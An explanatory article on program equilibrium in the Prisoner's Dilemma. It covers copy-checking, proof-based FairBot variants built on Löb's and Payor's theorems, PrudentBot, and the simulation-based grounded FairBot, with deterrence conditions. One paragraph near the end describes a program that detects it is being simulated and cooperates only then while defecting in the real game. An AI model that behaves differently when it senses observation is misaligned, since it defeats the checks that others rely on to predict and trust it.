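# Proof-based and simulation-based programs as means of retaliation

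## How can a program punish an opponent whose code it can read?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other programs and outputs the player's action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. In an ordinary one-shot game, everybody moves at the same time and the game then ends, so nobody can retaliate against a bad move. In a program game, a program can retaliate because it can read its opponent's code and make its own action depend on what the opponent is about to do.

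To punish an opponent, a program must first find out what the opponent is about to do. It can search for a formal proof about the opponent's output, or it can run the opponent, with a small chance of stopping at each step so that two programs running each other do not go on forever. The two methods differ in how much computation they need, how they treat opponents that randomize or make errors, and whether they can answer a small offence with a small punishment.

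### The threat in a conditional branch

The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a podcast interview with Filan, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gave a simpler description of the same game, in which each player either raises their own payoff by 1 (defects) or raises the other player's by 3 (cooperates). Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the other player's defection lowers the first player's payoff by 3 whatever the first player does. Without access to each other's code, both players defect and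 get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Suppose that one player submits a program of the form "if the opponent meets some condition, cooperate; otherwise defect". The second branch is a threat, and the machine carries it out without anyone having to decide later whether to follow through. This automatic enforcement matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the punisher loses nothing by punishing because defection yields a payoff 1 higher anyway. There, the code adds a reliable promise, in the first branch, to cooperate with an opponent that meets the condition. Without that promise the threat would be worthless, since the opponent would face defection either way. In other games the harshest available punishment can also hurt the punisher, so automatic enforcement matters more.

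*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* groups program equilibrium with price-matching clauses, in which a seller promises in advance to match any competitor's price. A competitor's price cut then triggers an automatic matching cut, and in some models of oligopoly such clauses make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

### Cooperating with copies

The oldest program of this kind cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found it independently and learned of McAfee's version only shortly before his own article was printed. Ariel Rubinstein presented it again in 1998, as did Tennenholtz (2004) in *Program Equilibrium*, which gave the solution concept its name.

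A program can recognize its own text without containing a complete copy of itself. Howard's program does this in 37 lines of BASIC. The first eighteen lines are instructions, the next eighteen repeat those instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program reads the opponent's listing line by line and checks it against the stored text twice, once as instructions and once as data. If every line matches, the opponent is a copy.

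Two copy-checkers are a program equilibrium because, against a copy-checker, a player who submits a copy gets 3, while a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1. Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copy-checkers and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. His payoffs were slightly different: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector whose opponent gets 0. Each unconditional defector ends with 9 points and each copy-checker with 13, because both types get 1 against a defector, but against a copy-checker, another copy-checker gets 2 and a defector gets 1.

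Tennenholtz extended the idea to any game with finitely many players and strategies. His folk theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly randomized, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their threat point, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1. The proof uses a longer copy-checker, which stores every player's agreed strategy and, for each player who might deviate, the strategies the others use to hold that player to the threat point. Each copy compares its own text with everyone else's and looks up the matching response.

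The name comes from the folk theorems for repeated games, where players sustain much the same range of outcomes by threatening to punish in later rounds. Here the threat is in the program's conditional branch instead. The range is wide and includes some unattractive outcomes. In one equilibrium Oesterheld describes in the interview, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always does. With the payoffs above, the first gets 3.4 and the second 1.8. The second accepts this because submitting any other program would make the first always defect, leaving the second with 1 at best. The second would rather defect only if the first cooperated less than a third of the time, because cooperating would then bring it less than 1.

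### Why comparing texts punishes the wrong programs

The copy-checker punishes any difference in text, however trivial. If a second programmer with the same idea and the same intentions leaves an extra space somewhere, both programs defect. The same happens if one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Each version cooperates with its own copies but defects against the other. Howard himself expected a population of almost identical types that cooperate within a type and never across types, and remarked that this was "scarcely unknown in the real world". *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Howard's own program and McAfee's would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote in BASIC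 and McAfee in the language of recursion theory.

The two reordered programs defect against each other because their code is written differently, and neither has established that the other will defect. One could still object that the punishment is deserved, since the other version does defect. Filan made a similar point in the interview, saying that the two programs really do behave differently because each cooperates with a different opponent. The objection doesn't apply to the program that cooperates with everybody, which never defects but which the copy-checker defects against too.

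Several people have tried to let a program cooperate with more than exact copies of itself. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. Mikio Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, generalized Howard's program to one that also recognizes similar programs. LaVictoire and colleagues considered a list of approved opponents and found it brittle, because the people who write any two cooperating programs still have to anticipate each other. These approaches all help when the players can talk beforehand, but they do little for two people who write their programs separately and perhaps years apart, which seems the more likely case in practice.

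### Running the opponent

The obvious fix is to respond to the opponent's behaviour instead of its text. A program can run the opponent's code, with its own source as the input, and copy the output. This works well as long as only one player does it. The opponent then does better by cooperating, because the program will match whichever move it makes.

If both players submit a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result, neither program ever produces an output. To find its action, the first program runs the second, which must run the first to find its own action, and so on without end. This problem doesn't arise for Tennenholtz, because his programming language has no loops and his programs only compare texts, which always takes a finite time. Oesterheld's 2022 note mentions another convention, which counts a program that fails to halt as having defected. The two copiers then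 get 1 each, although each would have cooperated if the other had.

A time limit does not help either. Howard considered a program that runs its opponent for at most N steps, copies the result if there is one, and defects otherwise. This program does well against slower programs but fails against its own copy. A complete run includes a simulation of the opponent plus at least one further step. Against a copy, the simulated run is identical to the run that contains it, so if the run finished within N steps, it would have to be longer than itself. The run therefore takes more than N steps, the limit expires on both sides, and both programs defect. Howard concluded that programs of this type form a hierarchy in which a program with a larger N can always forecast one with a smaller N, and no program is at the top.

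Even if the halting problem were solved, two programs that both follow the rule "do what the other does" could satisfy it by both cooperating or both defecting, and nothing in the code selects one outcome. A working method has to ensure that the computation ends, and that the result is cooperation when each program is written to cooperate with a cooperating opponent.

A program can use a proof or a simulation to decide whether to defect against its opponent. The proof-based FairBot, which LaVictoire and colleagues analysed, cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two such programs find the proofs they need and cooperate with each other, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The grounded FairBot, from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), cooperates outright with a small grounding probability ε. Otherwise it simulates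 the opponent and copies the result. Because each program has this chance of cooperating without running a simulation, the chain of simulations is certain to end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer count it as an advantage that simulation-based programs treat two opponents alike if they act alike.

### How much punishment is enough

A program's response function p describes how strongly it responds to its opponent's behaviour. If the opponent defects against the program with probability q, the program punishes it by defecting with probability p(q). The opponent's code determines q. The program cannot respond to the action that the opponent's random draw produces, because the two programs act at the same time.

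The deterrence condition follows from the two differences in the payoff table. The opponent starts from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. It gains 1 whenever it defects, which happens with probability q, and loses 3 whenever the program punishes, which happens with probability p(q). Its expected payoff is therefore

3 + q − 3p(q).

If the program never punishes a full cooperator, so that p(0) = 0, the opponent can get 3 by cooperating. Defecting with probability q brings no profit as long as 3 + q − 3p(q) is at most 3, which means

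p(q) ≥ q/3.

To deter every opponent, the program must satisfy this condition for every q between 0 and 1. The derivation does not assume that the two random draws are independent, because each player's action adds a separate amount to the payoff.

Punishing with probability one third is enough to cancel the gain of 1 that an opponent gets by always defecting. In the interview, Oesterheld wondered how much a program should punish an opponent for defecting 5% more, and said that game theory leaves such things unclear. The equilibrium condition does give a minimum of one sixtieth, or about 1.7%, but it sets no upper limit on punishing a defector, so it doesn't settle whether a program should punish harder than that. The fraction also depends on the payoffs. In Howard's version of the game, a player still gains 1 by defecting but loses only 2 when the other player defects, so the threshold is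 q/2.

The programs below are judged by the condition p(q) ≥ q/3. Against an opponent that decides without running any other program, the naive copier runs the opponent once and repeats what it sees. It therefore defects with probability q, which is three times what deterrence requires. Its only flaw is that it fails to halt against another naive copier. The copy-checker's response can't be written as a function of q, because an exact copy and a program that always cooperates both have q = 0, yet the copy-checker spares the copy and always punishes the other. An opponent that is not a copy faces p = 1 whatever it does, so its expected payoff is q and its best reply is to defect all the time. The threat therefore deters only players who can submit the exact text.

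A punisher can go wrong by punishing a cooperator or by sparing a defector. It spares a defector when p(q) falls below q/3 for some q, because an opponent then profits by defecting with probability q. LaVictoire and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates. The copy-checker is unexploitable, but so is a program that always defects, and that program gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

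A program punishes cooperators if p(0) is above zero. Against an opponent that always cooperates, this earns the punisher 4 points instead of 3, so it may not be a mistake. Against an opponent that reads code and answers defection with defection, it can reduce both players' payoffs from 3 to 1. Punishing cooperators also weakens the deterrent, because an opponent compares the punishment for defecting with the punishment it would receive if it cooperated. The full condition for deterrence is therefore p(q) ≥ p(0) + q/3. Since no probability exceeds 1, a program that punishes full cooperators more than two thirds of the time cannot deter an opponent from always defecting, even if it always punishes defection.

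## How does a program that searches for proofs decide whether to punish?

The proof-based FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It searches for the proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can encode any program as a number and describe its run in a formula about numbers, so "this program outputs cooperation" becomes a statement that may or may not have a proof in Peano arithmetic.

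*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a longer version of the paper by LaVictoire and colleagues, analysed an idealized FairBot that considers proofs of every length. A real program can only search for proofs up to a certain length, but FairBot still cooperates with its copy if that limit is high enough.

If arithmetic proves nothing false, as nearly every mathematician believes, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because there is no proof that the opponent cooperates. The opponent gets 3 if it cooperates and FairBot can prove it, and at most 1 otherwise.

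FairBot punishes by default, defecting whenever its search fails to find a proof that the opponent will cooperate. It doesn't have to establish that the opponent has done anything wrong. It therefore punishes every program that always defects, but it also punishes a cooperator whose code it can't analyse. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) calls the program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and counts this severity as an advantage. An opponent made of "spaghetti code" gets no reward for cooperating, so players have a reason to write programs that others can read. The drawback is that even a well-meaning opponent with messy code has no reason to cooperate until somebody rewrites it, because FairBot will defect whatever it does.

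### Löb's theorem

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished 2012 draft. Each cooperates only if it first proves that the other does, so they seem to face the same endless regress as two programs that simulate each other. Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the search would end without a proof and the program would defect.

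His proof rests on Löb's theorem. Write □P for "arithmetic proves P" and → for "if ..., then ...". The theorem is:

If arithmetic proves □P → P, then arithmetic proves P.

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. This is surprising because □P → P means only that if arithmetic proves P, then P is true, which anyone who trusts arithmetic would accept for every P, true or false. For example, "if arithmetic proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is true because arithmetic doesn't prove that 0 = 1.

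The example also yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Since 0 = 1 is false, the conditional amounts to the claim that arithmetic never proves that 0 = 1, or equivalently, that arithmetic is consistent. If arithmetic proved this claim, it would also prove that 0 = 1, by Löb's theorem. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if arithmetic proves this sentence, then P". Assume that arithmetic proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

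1. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, so arithmetic also proves that Ψ has a proof.
2. Ψ together with "Ψ has a proof" gives P. So if Ψ has a proof, P has one too.
3. By the assumption, P is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, then P.
4. Line 3 is exactly what Ψ asserts, so arithmetic has now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, line 3 gives P.

### Two FairBots

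Let A stand for "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B for "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues derive mutual cooperation in five lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each.
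4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as P.

Line 1 can be proved in arithmetic by inspecting the code, and the rest follows by logic. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, both searches find one, and both programs then cooperate. There is no regress, because neither program has to reproduce the other's search step by step.

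The derivation doesn't assume that the programs have the same text. One can be written in BASIC and the other in Python. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems share a core that supports Löb's theorem and can verify line 1. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, two FairBots cooperate even though one's axioms include the statement that arithmetic is inconsistent and the other's include the statement that it is consistent.

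### Working out a match on a chain of worlds

FairBot belongs to a family that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what arithmetic proves about the opponent's behaviour, either against the agent itself or against a fixed list of simpler modal agents. More exactly, the agent cooperates if a certain formula of provability logic holds, and every mention of the opponent's actions in that formula stands behind a □. If arithmetic proves that two opponents always act alike, a modal agent treats them alike. The copy-checker doesn't, so it is not a modal agent. (Critch and colleagues were unsure whether logicians had established versions with limited proof length for the whole family.)

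One can work out what two modal agents do to each other without searching for proofs, by evaluating their formulas on a chain of possible worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. □P holds at a world if P holds at all earlier worlds. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so □P holds there for every P, including false ones. World 0 represents an imaginary situation in which arithmetic is inconsistent and proves everything.

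Each agent's action at a world depends only on actions at earlier worlds, so we can fill in a table of actions from the top down without circularity. An agent's real action is the one its column settles on. Arithmetic proves a statement about the match exactly when it holds at every world, including world 0.

The table gives FairBot's action against another FairBot, against a program that always defects (DefectBot) and against one that always cooperates (CooperateBot).

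| World | Against another FairBot | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| all later | cooperates | defects | cooperates |

At world 0 every statement counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates with every opponent. At world 1 it cooperates only with opponents that cooperated at world 0. It therefore defects against DefectBot from world 1 onward. Two FairBots both cooperate at world 0, so they also cooperate at world 1, and by the same reasoning at every later world.

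The rule "do what the other does" leaves open whether the programs cooperate or defect, but the proof search settles it. The programs cooperate because a proof triggers cooperation, and at world 0 all proofs exist.

In the DefectBot column, the statement that FairBot defects is true but can't be proved in arithmetic, because it fails at world 0. This matters for PrudentBot below. A proof would have to show that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but an inconsistent system would contain a proof that it does. Adding the axiom that arithmetic is consistent rules out world 0 and makes the statement provable.

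LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does calculations of this kind efficiently, even though the agents themselves could never run because their searches are unlimited.

### Requiring proof of the offence

FairBot defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Many people will think a program should instead cooperate unless it proves that its opponent defects against it. Critch and colleagues define such a program, called CUPOD for "cooperate unless proof of defection". CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, for the same reason that FairBot never cooperates with a defector. It also punishes DefectBot, provided that its limit on proof length is high enough. Many readers have therefore expected CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot.

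Two CUPODs defect against each other. Let A and B now stand for the two programs' defections. Each program defects if it finds a proof that the other does, so □A → B and □B → A, and lines 2 to 5 of the FairBot derivation follow unchanged. These lines prove that both programs defect, and both programs find this proof and act on it. On the chain of worlds, both defect at world 0, where every proof exists, and therefore at every later world.

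Each CUPOD correctly proves that its opponent defects, but neither would have defected without the proof. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld pointed out that the logic treats "cooperate" and "defect" as just two labels. If a program outputs label A on proof that the opponent outputs label A, and label B otherwise, then two copies will both output A, whatever A means. Filan compared this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where one should choose the good one. A comment on the post *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls the bad case "harmful fatalism", since the program responds to a proof that a bad outcome will occur by bringing it about.

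CUPOD does even worse against FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that CUPOD cooperates, which means proving that CUPOD's search fails. Arithmetic can't prove that an unlimited search fails, because a search in an inconsistent system would find a proof of anything. FairBot therefore defects. For the same reason, CUPOD can't prove that FairBot defects, so it cooperates. FairBot gets 4 and CUPOD gets 0. This result is for the idealized programs. Critch and colleagues conjecture the same outcome for programs with a limit on proof length, but list it as an open problem.

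Requiring positive proof of an offence before retaliating works against opponents that always cooperate or always defect. But when both sides adopt this requirement and can read each other's code, each punishes the other, and when only one side adopts it, a FairBot on the other side can defect unpunished. Rewording the condition for punishment doesn't help. Critch and colleagues tried DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Two DIMCIDs defect against each other, and so do a DIMCID and a CUPOD.

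Critch and colleagues apply this to human institutions. Two organizations may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, so they could start to defect if they reveal their inner workings. An institution about to do this should therefore first move from a CUPOD-like policy to a DUPOC-like one. The paper includes a draft "cooperative affidavit", in which two DUPOC-like institutions jointly predict that they will cooperate. The affidavit gives each side the grounds for cooperation that its policy requires, but it isn't a contract and adds no enforcement.

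The advice seems sensible, but it rests on an analogy. Organizations rarely act on formal proofs, and Barasz and colleagues did not think their theorems applied straightforwardly to governments or corporations.

### Proving only a conditional

FairBot has to prove that the opponent cooperates, whereas CIMCIC, another program from Critch and colleagues, only has to prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy this is trivial, because both halves of the conditional are the same statement, and "if P, then P" can be proved without Löb's theorem. Oesterheld used CIMCIC in the interview as his simplest example of the proof-based approach. It still cooperates if the copy has an extra space or a reordered branch, since it is easy to prove that the two programs produce the same output.

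CIMCIC is also unexploitable. It cooperates only if it has proved that its cooperation implies its opponent's, so whenever it cooperates, its opponent does too.

With unlimited proofs, CIMCIC punishes in exactly the same cases as FairBot, even though the statement it must prove is weaker. Let A be "CIMCIC cooperates" and B "the opponent cooperates". CIMCIC cooperates only if it finds a proof of A → B, and arithmetic can check any proof that exists, so A → □A. Whenever CIMCIC cooperates, arithmetic therefore proves both A and A → B, and so proves B. Conversely, any proof of B is also a proof of A → B, which leads CIMCIC to cooperate. CIMCIC thus cooperates exactly when arithmetic proves that the opponent does, which is FairBot's rule, although it has a shorter route to cooperation with its copies.

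James Payor, whose lemma Andrew Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* (2023), found another short route. Payor's lemma is that if arithmetic proves □(□P → P) → P, then it proves P. The whole proof takes six lines:

1. P → (□P → P). This is a tautology.
2. □P → □(□P → P). If arithmetic proves P, it can use line 1 to prove the rest.
3. □(□P → P) → P. This is the assumption.
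4. □P → P. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P). Arithmetic has just proved line 4.
6. P. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

No sentence like Ψ appears. Critch used the lemma for groups of three or more. Each program cooperates if it proves the statement "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates", and otherwise defects. If P is "everyone cooperates", the programs' rules together give line 3, so everyone cooperates. Critch counted about 6 lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

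The threat in this scheme is collective. If one member always defects, "everyone cooperates" is false, and the statement the others have to prove amounts to the consistency of arithmetic. They can't prove that, so they all defect.

A post of March 2026, *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, adapted the idea to two players. (Kripke frames are systems of possible worlds, such as the chain above.) Its "Payorian FairBot" cooperates if it proves the statement "if it is provable that I cooperate, then the opponent cooperates". The post argues for this program on the grounds that its reasoning feels natural, since each player imagines the other imagining it and stops there. The proof of mutual cooperation goes two worlds deep, compared with four for the original FairBot.

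However, the two programs are the same. The argument about CIMCIC carries over with one extra step, from □A to □□A. "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", a follow-up from July 2026, acknowledges this.

### PrudentBot

All the programs that cooperate when they prove their opponent will cooperate also cooperate with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, since FairBot gets 3 when it could safely have defected and got 4. They give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it won't, whatever the host does. With suitable payoffs, the virus is therefore a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

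The example is facetious, as they admit, and it works partly because people don't care about viruses. Someone who cared enough about the opponent would have different payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the players only want points, the argument seems right.

PrudentBot is their attempt at a program that exploits opponents that never retaliate. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

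- Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Arithmetic, with the added axiom that arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, and the second checks whether the opponent ever punishes. On the chain of worlds, the added axiom means that the second condition ignores world 0. PrudentBot's actions are then:

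| World | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against another PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | defects | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| all later | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 1, so it fails the second condition and PrudentBot defects against it from world 2 on. FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot from world 1 on, so they meet the condition.

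PrudentBot needs the added axiom because without it the second condition would include world 0, where FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate even with DefectBot. PrudentBot would then treat both as opponents that never retaliate, and defect against FairBot and its own copies. Barasz and colleagues note that even stronger axioms in the second condition would do no harm and would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents.

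*Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that cooperation of this kind is fragile because it can depend on whether the programs reason from arithmetic alone or also assume that arithmetic is consistent, even though anyone who trusts arithmetic should accept that assumption. This objection mostly doesn't apply to plain FairBots, as the example with contradictory axioms shows, but it does apply to PrudentBot.

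WaitFairBot is a more troubling case. Barasz and colleagues define it as a FairBot that defects at every world up to some number K, and afterwards cooperates if the opponent has cooperated from world K on. Both WaitFairBot and FairBot would cooperate with CooperateBot. But FairBot needs a proof that also holds at world 0, where WaitFairBot defects, so the two punish each other permanently. For large enough K, every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot.

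### Is DefectBot the right test?

PrudentBot is supposed to find out whether it could defect without being punished, but it tests whether DefectBot could. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* writes that the choice of DefectBot "seems a little hacked", and that the relevant question is whether the opponent would defect against PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected.

An opponent that punishes DefectBot may not punish PrudentBot for defecting, and vice versa. Suppose an opponent recognizes DefectBot by its text, defects against it, and cooperates with every other program. PrudentBot cooperates with this opponent and gets 3, although it could have defected and got 4. Now suppose another opponent always cooperates with DefectBot but treats all other programs as FairBot would. PrudentBot defects, the opponent defects in return, and both get 1 when they could have cooperated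 and got 3.

Behaviour towards third parties is even less reliable as the only evidence. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program can exploit JustBot by checking whether its opponent's text is FairBot's, cooperating if it is and defecting otherwise. PrudentBot avoids this because its first condition concerns how the opponent behaves towards PrudentBot itself.

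Modal agents, however, need the third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent considers only how the opponent acts against it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Against CooperateBot, the statement "the opponent cooperates with me" holds at every world. Against FairBot, the statement means "arithmetic proves that I cooperate", which also holds at every world because arithmetic does prove it. The agent receives the same information in both cases, so it must act the same way.

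No test could suit every opponent. TrollBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it punishes programs for retaliating against DefectBot.

### Why a program can't just ask what happens if it defects

The direct test would be for the program to search for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent still cooperates", and to defect if it finds one. But a program that uses this test, and also needs a proof that the opponent cooperates before it cooperates itself, never cooperates with any opponent. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever Q is true, so any proof that the opponent cooperates also proves that it cooperates if the program defects.

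Suppose the program instead cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of "if I defect, the opponent defects." A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so the program can prove this one by proving that it won't defect. Against CooperateBot, a proof that the program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it finds such a proof and cooperates, even though CooperateBot never retaliates.

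In the comments on the 2026 post, its author tried a stronger hypothesis. The proposed program cooperates if it can show that the opponent would cooperate if there were a *proof* that the program cooperates, and would defect if there were a *proof* that the program defects. This looks promising because a FairBot opponent does respond to proofs.

The proposed program defects only when its search fails, and by incompleteness, arithmetic can prove that such a search fails only if arithmetic is inconsistent. "Suppose that there is a proof that I defect" therefore amounts to "suppose that arithmetic is inconsistent". Under that assumption, FairBot finds proofs of everything, including a proof that its opponent cooperates, and so it cooperates. The test thus makes FairBot look like an opponent that tolerates defection, so the program defects against it. The post's author had been surprised to need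 a consistency assumption even to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and conceded that this result "seems fatal" to the proposal.

Adding the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom, as PrudentBot does, makes the test fail in the other direction. The hypothesis that the program's defection is provable now contradicts the axiom. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that CooperateBot would defect, so CooperateBot passes again and the program cooperates with it.

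DefectBot avoids both failures because it defects without searching for a proof. A short proof in arithmetic shows that it defects, and that proof doesn't imply that arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot can therefore check how the opponent treats a program that provably defects, but that program can't be PrudentBot itself.

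## How does a program that simulates its opponent decide whether to punish?

A simulating program runs its opponent's code and reacts to the result, without analysing how the code works. The grounded FairBot follows three steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program, giving it the grounded FairBot's own source code as input.
3. Output whatever action that run produces.

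In step 2, the grounded FairBot has to run the opponent on FairBot's code, because it needs to find out how the opponent acts against FairBot. If it ran the opponent on the opponent's own code instead, a copy-checker would recognize its own text and cooperate in the simulation. The grounded FairBot would then cooperate too, and the copy-checker would defect in the actual game.

The grounded FairBot only needs to be able to run its opponent's code, whereas the proof-based FairBot must be able to analyse it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, which can be run even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output.

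### One run, level by level

Suppose that two copies, A and B, play each other with ε = 0.1. At each level the running program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.1. One possible run of A goes like this:

| Level | Program running | Number drawn | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the actual game) | A | 0.62 | runs B |
| 1 | B | 0.35 | runs A |
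| 2 | A | 0.04 | cooperates outright |

B at level 1 copies the cooperation from level 2, and A at level 0 copies it from B. The actual B does its own run with different random numbers. That run may stop immediately or after thirty levels, but it also ends in cooperation.

The chance that a run contains at least n simulations is (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.5% for 50 simulations. The chance shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the run ends with probability 1.

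The ε clause also determines which action the programs choose. The program at the bottom of the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the action of the one below. If the programmer had written "defect" in step 1, two copies would always defect. As with the proof-based programs, mutual cooperation depends on how the programmer writes the program.

The same result follows from a little algebra. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B defect against each other. Each program copies the other unless it cooperates outright, so

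a = (1−ε)b and b = (1−ε)a.

Together, these equations give a = (1−ε)²a, whose only solution is a = 0 if ε is positive. If ε is zero, they reduce to a = b, which any probability satisfies. This indeterminacy was the problem with the naive copiers. Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, so a grounded FairBot also reaches mutual cooperation with a naive copier.

People discussed the idea on web forums for years before anyone published it. In one discussion, someone proposed a program that runs its opponent's code. A commenter replied that it would get stuck in a loop against itself, and suggested making it cooperate outright 1% of the time. Jessica Taylor later described a related program, NicerBot, which asks a hypothetical oracle how likely the opponent is to cooperate, then cooperates with that probability. Oesterheld published the version above in his 2018 paper, along with a generalization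 to other two-player games.

### How strongly it punishes

If the opponent defects with probability q, the grounded FairBot defects only when it runs a simulation, which has probability 1−ε, and the simulated opponent defects, which has probability q. Its response function is therefore

p(q) = (1−ε)q.

It never punishes a full cooperator, since p(0) = 0. Deterrence requires p(q) ≥ q/3 for every q, so 1−ε must be at least one third:

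ε ≤ 2/3.

Oesterheld gives this bound for a pair of grounded FairBots. Their grounding probabilities may differ, as long as neither exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero. With Howard's payoffs, where the threshold is q/2, the same calculation gives ε ≤ 1/2.

At ε = 2/3, the punishment cancels the gain from defecting, so the opponent gets 3 whatever it does. With a smaller ε, the punishment exceeds the gain, but the program takes longer to run. The opponent's expected payoff is 3 + q − 3(1−ε)q. For ε = 0.1 this is 3 − 1.7q, so an opponent that always defects (q = 1) gets 1.3.

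Against a program that always defects, every simulation returns defection, so the grounded FairBot defects with probability 1−ε and cooperates with probability ε. Its expected payoff is 1−ε, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, while the defector gets 1 + 3ε. The proof-based FairBot never makes this mistake, but the grounded FairBot can't avoid it entirely, because the clause that ends the regress has to apply before the program has any information about the opponent.

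This assumes that the opponent acts the same way in the simulation as in the actual game. In theory it does, because it gets the same input both times. But on a real computer, it might detect from the clock or the number of nested calls that another program is running it. It could then cooperate whenever it is simulated, defect in the actual game, and get 4 every time. Whoever runs the game has to hide such clues from the programs.

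### From repeated games to programs

The grounded FairBot resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Oesterheld used this resemblance to generalize the grounded FairBot into the grounded π-bot. The programmer chooses an opening action and a policy π, which assigns a reply to each action the opponent might take. With probability ε the program plays the opening action. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and plays π's reply to the simulated action. For the grounded FairBot, the opening action is cooperation and π copies the opponent's action.

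Other policies suit other games. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentioned policies that are always slightly more cooperative than the opponent. Suppose each player chooses a contribution from 0 to 10, and both submit a program that contributes 0 if it doesn't simulate its opponent and otherwise contributes one more than the simulated opponent, up to the maximum. The last program in the chain of simulations contributes 0, the one simulating it contributes 1, and so on. With ε = 0.01, the chance of at least ten simulations is about 90%, so each player usually contributes 10.

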